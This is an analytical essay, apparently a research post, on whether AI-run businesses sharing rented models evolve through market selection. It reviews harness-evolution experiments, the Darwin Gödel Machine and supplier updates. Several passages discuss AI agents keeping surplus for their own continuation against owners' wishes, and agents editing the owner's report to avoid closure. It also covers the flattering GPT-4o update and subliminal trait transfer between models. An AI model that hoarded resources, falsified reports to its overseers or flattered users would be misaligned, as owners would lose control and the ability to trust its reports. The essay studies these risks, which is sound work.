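The scores leave out cost. In *Agents' Last Exam*, Claude Code running Claude Fable 5 completed 22.0% of the tasks for $2,402, while Cursor running its own model, Composer 2.5, completed 20.4% for $87. Each additional task Claude Code completed therefore cost nearly $1,000, which few poster shops could earn back. The harness can also affect profit more than scores. In the coding experiment, moving GPT-5.4 from the minimal harness to the improved one raised its score by 3.5 points and cut its bill from $34 to $22.

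Skill is also a different trait from self-perpetuation, which could be measured, for example, by the share of its surplus that a shop keeps for its own continuation. A very capable agent might still pay every dollar to its owner rather than hoard cash or set up successors. The model's 58% share of the variation in medical scores therefore can't be used to estimate its share of the variation in hoarding.

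The same kind of experiment could measure that share directly, by giving each combination of model and harness a simulated business with a surplus and recording how much it kept. The result would probably depend on how much the owner's instructions specify. If owners fix the monthly payment they receive, and the agents obey, nearly all the variation would come from the firms. If owners tell the agent only to run the business well, the model's tendencies would have more influence, and all of that provider's customers would share them.

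## Whether a firm's own layer can be inherited and improved by selection

Even if every poster shop rented the same model, each would still own the files around it. Founders can copy those files exactly, agents can edit them, and customers can reward the shops whose edits work. This is the most serious objection to the claim that a shared model stops firms from evolving. Several experiments are relevant because they hold the model fixed and change only what surrounds it.

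### Instructions

A founder can copy an instruction file without error, but may want a new version instead. In the simulated market for arithmetic answers, Pilgrim and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite a successful agent's instructions for each newcomer. The agents learned nothing, since they had no feedback or memory and nobody told them how the market paid. Any improvement had to come from which instructions survived and how the model rewrote them.

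Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for every answer. In one market a wrong answer cost 500, so an agent had to be right four times out of five to break even. In the other, errors cost nothing but each token of output (a word or part of a word) cost one unit, so an agent broke even at 100 tokens per answer. The first agents in that market used about 309 tokens. The last used 160, and their instructions by then included lines such as "You are a silent calculator".

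Family trees show that this selection was thorough. When text cost money, an average of only 1.3 of the 20 founding lineages lasted to the end, and in eight of the ten runs every final agent descended from a single founder. When the researchers removed agents at random instead, an average of 6.7 lineages lasted.

Selection was less drastic in the market that punished errors, where 5.1 lineages lasted. Fewer than one agent per round went bankrupt there, so a whole run had about 18 replacements, too few to replace all 20 original agents. Accuracy still more than doubled, probably mostly because selection spread the simple habit of writing out the working, which some early agents already had. That supports the reader of Yudkowsky's post who argued that an existing variant can take over quickly. It is only weak evidence that hundreds of small edits could build up into something complicated.

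### Memory, tools and harness code

In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) let agents revise a whole harness while the model, GPT-5.4, stayed the same. The first harness had one tool, for running commands. In each of ten rounds, one agent attempted the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2. A second agent read the records and looked for the cause of each failure. A third edited the harness and wrote down which tasks each edit should fix and which it might break. After the next round, the system compared these predictions with the results and undid edits that had not worked. The share of tasks solved rose from 69.7% to 77.0% in about 32 hours. The share for OpenAI's Codex harness was 71.9%.

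Lin and colleagues kept each part of the harness in its own files, so they could put one evolved part at a time back into the original harness.

| Parts taken from the evolved harness | All 89 tasks | 30 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.7% | 51.7% |
| Memory | 75.3% | 63.3% |
| Tools | 73.0% | 46.7% |
| Middleware | 71.9% | 50.0% |
| Standing instructions | 67.4% | 46.7% |
| All four | 77.0% | 53.3% |

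The memory held 12 lessons from earlier tasks. The main tool had become a 1,364-line program that showed the agent useful hints from files near each command. The middleware, software that runs between the model's steps, forced a final check before the agent could stop. All three can be copied perfectly, and a successor that received only the memory file would get 5.6 of the 7.3 points gained.

However, the separate gains from memory, tools and middleware added up to 11.1 points, more than the complete harness gained. Lin and colleagues explain that several parts push the agent towards the same final checks, so it wastes steps repeating them. On the hard tasks, memory alone beat the full harness by ten points. A founder who combined the best parts of three successful shops might therefore end up with a worse one.

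The new instructions did harm when used without the other new parts. They were 79 lines of general working rules that needed those parts to be useful. In the arithmetic market, instructions had decided the whole outcome because a single line could determine whether the model wrote out its working.

The harness improved through directed edits, not blind mutation. About 34% of the tasks the editing agent expected to fix were fixed, compared with 6.5% for random guesses. But it predicted only 11% of the tasks its edits would break, so testing still had to catch most of the damage. Only one harness was in use at a time, so this kind of gain would fall under the transmission term in Price's equation. The process resembles a firm changing itself more than a market in which some firms outlive others.

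Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, kept a population of harnesses. Their editing agent, Claude Code running Opus 4.6, could read the code, scores and full records of every earlier harness before writing new ones. No rule determined which earlier harnesses it built on, so a new harness could borrow from several. A typical run produced about 60 harnesses in 20 rounds. On Terminal-Bench 2, the best harness solved 76.4% of tasks with Opus 4.6, compared with 74.7% for Terminus-KIRA, a hand-built harness from which the search had started.

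On a text-classification task, Lee and colleagues also varied what the editing agent could see. The median new harness classified 34.6% of the texts correctly when the agent saw only the code and scores of earlier harnesses, and 50.0% when it also saw the records of each run. A founder who knows only which shops went bankrupt has even less information than a score provides. Much of the improvement in firms' own layers may therefore depend on reading a firm's records to find out why it succeeded, and rivals will rarely share their records.

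### Whether the gains carry over to new tasks

Both teams developed their Terminal-Bench harnesses on the same 89 tasks they used for the final score. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried Lin and colleagues' method with separate tasks for each stage. They evolved a harness on 45 tasks, chose the best version on 10 others and tested it on the remaining 34. The average score of three models was 63.2% both before and after evolution.

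They also compared harness evolution with plain repetition. With the original harness and five attempts at each task, the models solved 82.0% of all 89 tasks at least once, compared with 79.0% over five rounds of harness evolution. A better harness would still be useful to a firm's successor, whereas repeated attempts leave nothing to inherit. However, the result on new tasks suggests that the harness had not improved in any lasting way.

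The re-test was more limited than the original, with five rounds instead of ten, one attempt per task in each round, and no helper to collect ideas from public sources. Lin and colleagues had also tested their finished harness on 500 software repairs, where it scored 75.6% against 75.2% for the original harness, a negligible gain, though it used 12% fewer tokens. On the original tasks with other companies' models, it gained between 5.1 and 10.1 points. So a shop might keep much of its harness's improvement if it changed model provider, but might not if it changed its line of business.

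Lee and colleagues have better evidence of gains on new tasks. The text-sorting harness averaged 73.1% on nine new sets of texts, against 70.2% for the best hand-designed alternative. Another harness, which looked up solved examples before attempting olympiad mathematics, raised scores on 200 new problems by an average of 4.7 points across five models. Four of those models had not been used in the search for the harness. Looking up examples with an ordinary keyword search raised scores by 3.4 points.

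Harness changes helped most when an agent could keep revising during one long task. Wang and colleagues used ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules players must discover for themselves. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 43.3 points with a fixed harness, 59.3 when it could write itself notes, and 77.5 when it could also write new skills and tools. Running a poster shop is more like one of these games than like 89 unrelated repairs, because feedback arrives every day and earlier lessons still apply. A successor in the same trade could start with its parent's notes. But such advantages may not last. The newer Opus 5 earned a perfect score on all 25 public games with the note-taking harness alone, so the tools that had helped Opus 4.8 could not raise its score.

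### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The best-known experiment with branching descent is the system that Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built from coding agents that edit their own code. A Gödel machine is a hypothetical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin version tests each change instead. It starts with one simple agent in an archive and repeats four steps:

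1. The system picks a parent from the archive. Agents with high scores and few offspring have the best chance, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent reads the records of its own test, proposes one new feature and writes it into a copy of its code.
3. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks. If it does well enough, it attempts more.
4. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Otherwise the system discards it.

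The underlying models never changed. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test of software repairs, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The evolved agents could edit parts of a file instead of replacing all of it, and make several attempts and choose among them.

Some of the apparent progress was luck. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search, but 30.7% on the full test. The first agent scored about 14% on both, so the smaller set was not simply easier.

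The rest of the gain was real and carried over to another benchmark and another model. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the first agent's score. When Zhang and colleagues replaced its model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of a set of SWE-bench tasks, while the first agent with the same new model solved 19.0%. These experiments used models from 2024 and 2025 and started from a harness with two tools, so a well-equipped firm in late 2026 would have less to gain.

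Keeping an archive of earlier agents matters as much as the editing. Twice in the best agent's ancestry, an offspring scored lower than its parent but later had descendants that beat every earlier agent. In a version that kept only the latest agent, one bad edit made later progress harder. In a market, however, a shop that does worse than its parent may close before it leaves a better successor. Investors could partly correct this by keeping the files of failed firms and occasionally reviving one.

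Later systems changed what counts as a promising parent. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent by its clade, the agent and all its descendants. It also describes Live-SWE-Agent, which builds new tools while working on a task, without waiting for a new generation.

### Strategies passed between generations

The agents in all these experiments worked alone, but firms also have to deal with each other. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) studied whether agents could pass down ways of dealing with each other. Twelve agents, all on the same model, played a game in which one player gives away some of its resources and the recipient gets twice that amount. Everyone gains if everyone gives, but each player does better by keeping its own resources. Before giving, an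 agent could see how the recipient had recently treated others. After 12 rounds the richer half survived, and six new agents wrote their strategies after reading the survivors' strategies.

Over ten generations, cooperation increased with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, showed no reliable increase with Gemini 1.5 Flash and declined with GPT-4o. The rules and the method of inheritance were identical, so the difference came from the base model. Even with Claude, cooperation failed in two of five runs. In those two, the first generation gave away 44% and 47% on average, compared with 50% or more in the successful runs.

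The model probably affected both the selection and transmission terms of Price's equation. Selection favoured more generous agents in six generations of the best Claude run and two of the best GPT-4o run. New Claude agents were also often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were less generous. This is a transmission effect, and Vallinder and Hughes did not measure how much of the trend it explains. The copied strategies also gathered useless parts. One strategy from Claude's tenth generation increased donations near the end of the game, although agents never knew when it would end.

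*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) tested newer models in a different game, the repeated prisoner's dilemma, so it is not a replication. Each model wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, and populations of 12 agents then evolved until only one of these attitudes was left. In evenly mixed populations, cooperation was the most common outcome for ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompting style. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of the four models, whereas OpenAI's earlier model had come last in the donation game. A provider's next model may therefore differ from its last in how much it cooperates.

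Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that the provider is the strongest correlate of the outcome, but some of the results suggest that the firm's own layer may also matter. When eight of the twelve agents started out aggressive, aggression took over in 12% of runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6's first strategies and in 59% after Claude had criticised and rewritten them. Across the four models' first strategies, the rate varied less, from 12% to 36%. Zúñiga Bolívar also notes an apparent conflict with the finding by Willis and colleagues that newer models made outcomes worse for the group. In Willis and colleagues' simulation, a user's choice of model could also mutate, with a probability of 0.25% per generation, so a provider that had lost all its users could regain some.

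### Selection by researchers and selection by markets

In all of these experiments, people chose the tests and wrote the rules that determined which agents were copied. The arithmetic market comes closest to natural selection because agents went bankrupt from their own losses, but the researchers still set the prices and let only the most profitable agents reproduce. Founders of real shops can seldom see which rivals are most profitable, and they can copy a rival's prices more easily than its private instructions.

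Lin and colleagues could also rerun the same 89 tasks after every round of edits, but a shop cannot repeat a Christmas season to test whether a new pricing rule helped. The experiments therefore show that an agent's files can carry improvements, but not that firms would find them through competition.

Test designers can also block shortcuts. Lin and colleagues prevented the editing agent from switching off the scoring program, changing the model or raising the amount of reasoning. A shop's agents might take a similar shortcut by editing the report the owner uses to decide whether to keep the shop open. Selection would then spread instructions for writing favourable reports.

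### Retrained weights

Some companies publish the weights of their models. A firm can download one of these open-weight models, retrain it on its own records, and give the resulting file to its successors. The file can be copied exactly, and a successor can continue training where its parent stopped, so changes can accumulate, although new training may damage old skills. The model's habits then become part of what a firm inherits from its parent.

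A firm can combine this with changes to its harness. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) describes a way to train a model both to solve tasks and to edit its own harness. On the text-sorting task from *Meta-Harness*, a small model with about 8 billion weights achieved comparable results without a stronger outside model writing its harness.

Retrained models already form large family trees. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Benjamin Laufer, Hamidah Oderinwale and Jon Kleinberg, 2025) traced descent among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Related models resembled each other more than unrelated ones did. But two models with the same parent tended to be more alike than a parent and its offspring, which would be odd if changes were random. Developers evidently alter a parent in similar ways, for example by making a multilingual model English-only.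 In Price's equation, these shared changes belong in the transmission term, and they add little variation between siblings. The study compared the descriptions and labels that developers post with their models, so it does not measure how similarly the models behave.

Traits can also pass between retrained models without anyone copying a file. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained a second model on the numbers alone. The second model came to prefer owls too if both had started from the same base model, but generally not if their base models differed.

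A successor firm trained on its parent's output could inherit habits that nobody could find by reading the training data, and so resemble its parent more closely. But if a firm sold its records to rivals that had retrained the same base model, the rivals could pick up the same habits, and the firms would become more alike. A common base model may therefore reduce variation even among firms that each own their weights.

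A firm that uses open-weight models to stay independent of the closed providers also gives up some capability, because the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months. That lag may not matter to a shop that needs competent customer service, but it could matter a great deal to one whose agents bargain against agents running on the newest models.

Firms that stay with open weights still need to change models. When a better base model appears, a firm can keep its retrained weights and fall further behind, or start again from the new base. Its old weight changes will not work with the new model, though it can reuse its records and training method. Inherited weight changes can therefore accumulate only while firms keep the same base.

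### How inherited learning changes selection

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares the speed of selection with the speed of learning that successors inherit. Poster shops can illustrate the model. Each season, every shop stocks either railway posters or botanical prints, and only one kind sells. A family of shops that all stocked the same kind would die out in the first season in which the other kind sold. In the long run, a family grows fastest if the share of its shops that stock railway posters equals the probability that railway posters will sell.

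Suppose that this probability rises from 50% to 70%. A few families already stock railway posters in 70% of their shops, and the others are still at 50%. With selection alone, the better-adapted families have an average advantage in logarithmic growth of

Δ = 0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.5) ≈ 0.082

per generation. If they start as 1% of all shops, they need about 56 generations to reach half. If no family has the right mix at the start, selection can never produce it, because the model has no mutation.

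Now suppose that the other families learn, and that each generation closes a fraction λ of the gap between its own mix and the best one. Lo and Zhao measure the growth that a population loses by having the wrong mix, and prove that in the long run this loss shrinks exponentially at the following rates:

| Mechanism | Rate per generation |
|---|---|
| Selection alone | 2Δ |
| Selection and inherited learning | −2 ln(1 − λ) |
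| The same, with a search among n variants | −2 ln(1 − λ) + 2Gₙ |

In the example, inherited learning is faster than selection alone once λ exceeds about 8%. λ is the share of its error that a shop corrects, multiplied by the share of that correction its successor keeps. If a shop corrected half of its error and passed on 40% of the correction, λ would be 20%, and nine tenths of the gap would disappear in about ten generations, even if no shop had started with the right mix.

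The last row describes agents that try several variants of themselves and keep the best, much as in the harness experiments. Gₙ is the average benefit of the search. In the easiest problems it equals 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, so ten variants help only about three times as much as one. In harder problems it cannot exceed a fixed limit, however many variants the agents try.

The theory supports half of the objection. Firms on a shared model can keep improving, and improvements that successors inherit can spread much faster than they would through bankruptcies alone. But as other firms learn, they become more like the best-adapted firms, which lose their advantage. Learning therefore produces the improvement that selection would have produced, and uses up the variation that selection needs.

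One remedy is to create variation on purpose. Kruijssen (2026), in *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution*, made random changes to a group of simple statistical models after training. The changes made a typical model worse, but when the environment changed, the best model afterwards was an altered one in about 80% of cases. An investor with a hundred shops might accept this trade-off, but a single shop would have little reason to make itself worse to benefit the others.

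Lo and Zhao's results on speed also assume that learning moves in the right direction. If the evaluator that picks the best variant has the wrong target, more search makes firms adopt the wrong behaviour sooner, while their measured performance keeps improving. Selection on real outcomes can eventually correct this, but only if some firms behave differently. If every poster shop uses the same rented model to judge which edits are improvements, they may all make the same mistake, and there may be no better-adapted shop for selection to favour.

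## Supplier updates that change many firms at once

A supplier update is a change that a provider makes to a model or its rules and that reaches its customers at the same time. It may help or harm them. For example, if every poster shop gets the same mistake from the same rented model, the provider can remove the mistake by replacing the model. An update can change how hundreds of firms behave overnight, even though none of them has closed, left a successor or edited a file.

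### An update in Price's equation

In the example with three providers, one round of selection leaves A with 320 of the 1,000 shops, B with 400 and C with 280, and raises the average share of surplus that shops keep from 0.300 to 0.326. If A then updates its model and each of its customers keeps 0.10 less than before, the average falls by 0.032 to 0.294, which is more than the 0.026 gained from selection.

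The update can count as a round of its own. Every shop survives and none leaves a successor, so each contributes exactly one shop, itself, to the next round. Relative fitness is then 1 for all of them, so the selection term is zero and the equation reduces to

Δz̄ = E(Δz) = 0.32 × (−0.10) + 0.68 × 0 = −0.032

The whole change is in the transmission term. The result is the same if the update is counted as part of the round of selection and arrives just after the successors open. The transmission term then weights A's original 400 shops by their relative fitness of 0.8, which again gives 0.4 × 0.8 × (−0.10) = −0.032.

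Selection raised the average by 0.029, but imperfect copying lowered it by 0.003 and the update lowered it by 0.032, so it fell from 0.300 to 0.294. Anyone who compared only the start and the end might conclude that the market slightly penalises shops that keep more. To measure selection among AI-run firms, an economist would need to know when each provider changed its models as well as which firms closed.

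### What happens to the differences between firms

The effect of further selection depends on the differences that remain, so the change in the average is little help in predicting it. The table shows several updates applied to the market as it stands after the first round, assuming that new differences among each provider's customers have restored the old spread.

| Update | Change in average | Variance between providers | Variance within providers |
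|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.0137 | 0.0025 |
| Uniform shift: every shop keeps 0.10 less | −0.100 | 0.0137 | 0.0025 |
| One provider: A's customers keep 0.10 less | −0.032 | 0.0238 | 0.0025 |
| One provider: C's customers keep 0.20 less | −0.056 | 0.0021 | 0.0025 |
| Overwriting: every shop keeps its model's standard share | −0.002 | 0.0138 | 0 |
| Reordering: shops above their provider's average fall below it by as much, and the reverse | −0.004 | 0.0139 | 0.0025, in reverse order |

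A uniform shift moves the average furthest but does not change the differences among firms that selection acts on. It requires all three providers to make the same change, or a market with only one provider.

A change at one provider can strengthen or weaken later selection. A's customers already kept the least, so the update at A widens the gap. If the original fitness rule still holds, A's market share falls to about 20% in the next round instead of 24%, and selection between providers adds 0.048 to the average instead of 0.026. That is more than the update took away. The change at C brings its customers level with B's, which reduces the contribution of selection between providers to 0.005.

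Overwriting hardly changes the average, because it removes the shops' deviations both above and below it. But until shops find new ways to differ, selection within a provider has no variation to act on. Differences created by fine-tuning, which is extra training on a customer's own examples, can be lost this way. OpenAI shuts down the fine-tuned versions of a model along with the model itself, and after January 6, 2027 even existing customers will be unable to create new ones through its self-serve platform. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists a smaller loss. Starting with the interface version of October 21, 2026, customers can no longer set the model's temperature, which controls how random its choice of words is. A shop that had found a useful setting cannot pass it to a successor that uses the new interface.

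A shop's prompts are safer from supplier changes if it keeps them on its own machines. OpenAI set November 30, 2026 as the end date for prompts that customers had stored with it, and advised them to move the text into their own code. Moving the prompts preserves their wording, but they may not work as well with the next model.

### Harnesses fitted to the old model

Reordering happens when shops have adapted to one model and then receive another. Chao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *MoHA*, studied this with agents that answer questions about long videos. In each agent, one model plans the search and another inspects the footage. They began with a plain harness, tuned a separate copy for each of three planning models, and then ran each planning model in all four harnesses. In the table, the four harnesses represent four shops whose provider replaces Qwen3.5-9B with the larger Qwen3.5-27B.

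| Harness | Correct answers with the 9B model | Correct answers with the 27B model |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned for Qwen3.5-9B | 51.1% | 57.0% |
| Tuned for GPT-5.5 | 41.9% | 50.4% |
| Tuned for Qwen3.5-27B | 35.5% | 65.2% |
| Plain | 22.8% | 53.9% |

All four shops do better after the change, so an owner who looked only at their own shop's results would welcome it. Yet the harness tuned for GPT-5.5 drops from second place to last, below the untuned one, and the correlation between old and new scores is almost zero. Four harnesses are too few to establish a general rule, and one of them was tuned for the new model, which a shop would not normally have done before receiving it. Excluding that harness, the correlation is about 0.3, and the gap between best and worst shrinks from 28 points to 7.

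One cause is that the same component can help one model and hinder another. In Chao and colleagues' tuning tests, a step that re-examines the evidence before answering raised the 27B model's accuracy by 3.1 points but lowered the 9B model's by 26.6 and GPT-5.5's by 21.9. The tests used only 32 examples, so the gain amounts to one question, but the losses are too large to dismiss for that reason.

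Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *VERSE*, also found that harnesses tuned to one model mostly stop helping when the model changes. When the model stayed the same, the gains from their method carried over from Python to four other programming languages.

Several experiments suggest otherwise. In *HarnessCompass* (2026), a harness developed with GPT-5.4 raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 70.0% to 73.8% without adjustment. *MemoHarness* (2026) reports that a harness found with GPT-5.3-Codex improved all six other models tried, by 3.8 to 23.3 points. *HarnessNet* (2026) replaced the model in a team of four agents with one from a different family, and the team did about as well as before.

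These results conflict less than they appear to. Most of them compare a tuned harness with an untuned one, whereas a shop has to beat rivals who have also tuned theirs. A harness can still beat an untuned one but lose its rank among tuned harnesses, especially if its benefit varies sixfold between models. *AutoSaddler* (2026) comes closer to market conditions because it moved several tuned harnesses at once from Claude Opus 4.6 to the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. On Haiku, its own harness beat the default by 5.6 points, while the other two automatically tuned harnesses beat the default by only 1.4 and 0.2 points.

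An update within one provider's range may matter most to a firm that stays with that provider. *Harness^2* (2026) describes a harness that was refined for Gemini 3.5 Flash and then used with Gemini 3.7 Flash. With the newer model, it scored 6.4 points higher than the base harness on office tasks but only 0.3 points higher on code. On code, the same harness gave GLM-5, another company's model, a gain of 17.3 points. The refinements may no longer have been necessary for the newer Gemini.

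*Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) treats an agent's result as a ceiling, the best that any model could achieve through the agent's harness, minus a mismatch, the amount by which its actual model falls short. The ceiling does not depend on the model's weights, so a supplier update can change only the mismatch. A shop whose agent cannot see its stock levels will keep that handicap whichever model it rents. The paper's example changes the harness rather than the model, by letting the model make several clicks at once. This raised the ceiling slightly but raised the mismatch about ten times as much, so the model did worse until further training adapted it to the new harness. A shop that rents its model would have to adapt the harness instead.

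For a narrow task, written instructions seem to keep working quite well after a change of model. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software company Verint replaced the model behind a question-answering service that handles 5.3 million chats a month. The old prompt worked well on most of the eleven candidate models, and five attempts to adapt it for one of them produced nothing clearly better. However, two candidates could not reliably produce the format that the rest of the software needed, and a third did so only when the prompt included examples. If a provider switched a poster shop to such a model without warning, the printer might be unable to read the shop's orders, however good the judgement of the shop's agent was.

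Firms also differ in how well they cope with an update. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that Tursio took a couple of months to move to a new model version the first time, but only a couple of weeks once it had a set of tests and a guide for rewriting prompts. A founder can copy the tests. Updates gradually reduce the advantage of a harness tuned to one model, but they favour firms that can retune quickly, an ability that stays useful from one model to the next.

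### Updates described by the providers

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter users, confirm their doubts and urge impulsive actions. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see a problem, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a provider gives the model before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

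OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model in training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The new version did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for flattery and released the update.

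The average level of flattery thus rose and fell within a week, without any selection among the people and firms that used ChatGPT. Software that called GPT-4o directly could have avoided the episode by using one of OpenAI's dated versions, which stay fixed once released. OpenAI still offers two GPT-4o versions, from August and November 2024. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also promised users more control over how ChatGPT behaves.

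Dated versions did not protect customers from the faults that affected Claude a few months later, because a customer who had chosen a fixed version still depended on the computers that ran it. In August and early September 2025, three infrastructure bugs intermittently lowered the quality of Claude's answers. Anthropic blamed those bugs alone, according to its report as quoted by Willison. *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) gives the dates of two incidents. One affected a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4 requests from August 5 to September 4 and worsened in the last week. The other affected some Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 requests from August 26 to September 5. In the worst hour, a routing error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, according to an excerpt from InfoQ's report on Briefly.

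These bugs hurt some customers more than others by chance. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) notes that the problem at first looked like normal variation in performance. If an investor had closed the least profitable Claude-based shops at the end of that August, they would have closed some because their requests took the wrong route. A shared fault like this therefore lowers the heritability of profit while it lasts.

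A provider can also change its rules before it changes a model. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models should understand people's intentions well enough to use good judgement when instructions don't cover a situation, while staying faithful to human oversight. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully follow the new text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. Any effect on firms will therefore come when they adopt models trained on the revised rules, rather than on October 29 itself.

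Constantin adds that most of the rules are defaults that developers can override, so a new default affects only the firms whose instructions didn't already settle the matter. If half of A's 320 shops had fixed the share of surplus in their instructions, and the model followed them, the loss from the update would fall from 0.032 to 0.016. An update could also change how a model interprets the intention behind an instruction, and so change its behavior even when nobody has edited the file. A successor with an exact copy of its parent's instructions might therefore not behave as its parent once did.

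### Retired models

When a supplier retires a model, firms that have put off updating must switch. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for its generally available models and at least three for specialised versions, but may give only two weeks for previews. Anthropic gives at least 60 days. On September 30, 2026, it announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 and that requests to the model would fail after November 30. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* attributes Anthropic's retirements to the cost and complexity of keeping old models available. Anthropic preserves the weights, but customers can no longer use them.

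When a supplier retires several models, firms that used to differ can become more alike. On January 14, 2027, OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, and it recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for all four. Firms that behaved differently because they used different models from this group will lose those differences if they follow the recommendation.

Customers don't always switch to the replacement a provider recommends. When Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku, it recommended Claude Haiku 4.5, which had the best accuracy in Verint's tests. But that model cost more and was not available in every region Verint served. Casey and colleagues chose Alibaba's Qwen3-32B for most purposes and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite for processing files. They report that such forced moves happen about every 12 months, so a provider's customers regularly have occasion to switch to different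 models from one another.

Unlike the other updates, a retirement can also cause selection in the ordinary sense. If nobody at a shop switches models, its requests fail and it stops trading. Some intermediaries delay this. Databricks, a data platform that resells access to models, allows its customers 30 days even when the provider gives less notice. For the remaining days, it redirects their requests to a replacement if one is compatible and costs the same, so the shop keeps trading for the moment on a model it did not choose.

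### What keeps updates from arriving together

Firms adopt an update at different times over a period of months, because suppliers offer dated versions and give notice before retiring them. The timing varies further because Amazon Bedrock and Google's service for Claude models set their own retirement dates. OpenAI may also sell a customer dedicated capacity to keep a model running after its shutdown date.

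When shops adopt an update at different times, selection can act on the difference between versions. Suppose half of A's 320 shops have moved to the updated model and keep 0.10 less, and successors copy their parent's version. The variance among A's customers doubles, from 0.0025 to 0.0050, and shops on the old version leave about a third more successors than the others. Owners can also compare the two groups before the remaining shops move. Once A retires the old version, selection can no longer act on this difference and owners can no longer make the comparison.

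Having several providers reduces the size of a common change, but by less than their number suggests. Let σ be the typical size of the shift that each provider's update causes, sᵢ the share of firms that provider i serves, and ρ the correlation between the shifts of any two providers. The typical shift in the market average is then

σ √(Σsᵢ² + ρ(1 − Σsᵢ²))

When three providers supply 32%, 40% and 28% of firms and each provider's update shifts its own firms by 0.10, the average across all firms typically moves by 0.058 if the updates are independent. It moves by 0.082 if their correlation is 0.5, as might happen if the providers train on similar data and reward similar answers. If one provider supplied every firm, the average would move by 0.10.

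A firm that keeps open weights in its own files gets no update unless it installs one. That protects it from a bad update, but also means nobody else can repair its model.

### Common failure and gradual drift

A provider's ability to change every customer at once could be valuable if selection favours a dangerous trait. Suppose that keeping surplus is an early form of self-perpetuation, in which firms put their own continuation ahead of their owners' wishes. Ignoring the shops' own layers, selection in the example takes four rounds to raise the average from 0.30 to about 0.40, and an update by all three providers could reverse that in a day.

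Selection concentrates firms on one model, so an update to that model affects more of them. After five rounds, C serves 67% of the shops and the average is about 0.43. If C then retrained its model so that customers kept 0.20 instead of 0.50, the average would fall to about 0.23, well below its starting point. An update could also mistakenly lead C's customers to keep 0.70. That would raise the average by 0.13, slightly more than the five rounds of selection did, without any shop having to outcompete another.

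The beneficial update is also the harder one to complete. It changes the model, but a shop may have written the tendency into its own instructions, which a new model could follow just as well. Selection also favours the shops that the update misses. If the update brings every shop down to 0.20 except for 1% that use open weights or an old version and stay at 0.50, those shops each leave 1.75 times as many successors as the others, and after nine rounds they make up more than half of the market. An update can permanently remove a selected tendency only if it reaches nearly every shop, or if something keeps the exceptions from multiplying.

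A harmful update can spread without giving firms an advantage over their rivals. Drift through lineages is slow because it takes many closures and copies, so owners have time to notice it, and some unaffected firms remain for others to copy. A bad common update may leave no healthy firms among a provider's customers. Firms that depend on each other could then fail together, for example if every shop withheld payment from its suppliers in the same week.

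Failures that a supplier update causes across many firms are easier to reverse than gradual drift, though. OpenAI still had the earlier version of GPT-4o and restored it in about a day. A market that has drifted for years has no saved version to restore, and a regulator who wanted to undo the drift would have to examine thousands of private instruction files, each slightly different. Drift can also go unnoticed for longer, because a change of 0.026 per round is small compared with the ordinary differences between shops.

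How quickly people detect a shared failure depends on what has changed. Users noticed the flattery within days, while the first of the Claude bugs lasted a month. A tendency to withhold money from owners might go unnoticed until they asked for it. Shared models reduce the danger of slow accumulation but increase the danger of sudden, correlated change. The benefit outweighs the added risk only if the provider tests for the relevant trait, keeps the old version ready and is willing to return to it.

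Even quickly rolling back an update may not restore the firms completely. During four days on a flattering model, a shop's agent could record in its memory that the owner's plan to triple prices was excellent. The note would remain after the old model was restored, and the shop's successors would copy it.

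## Whether model providers are the population that evolves

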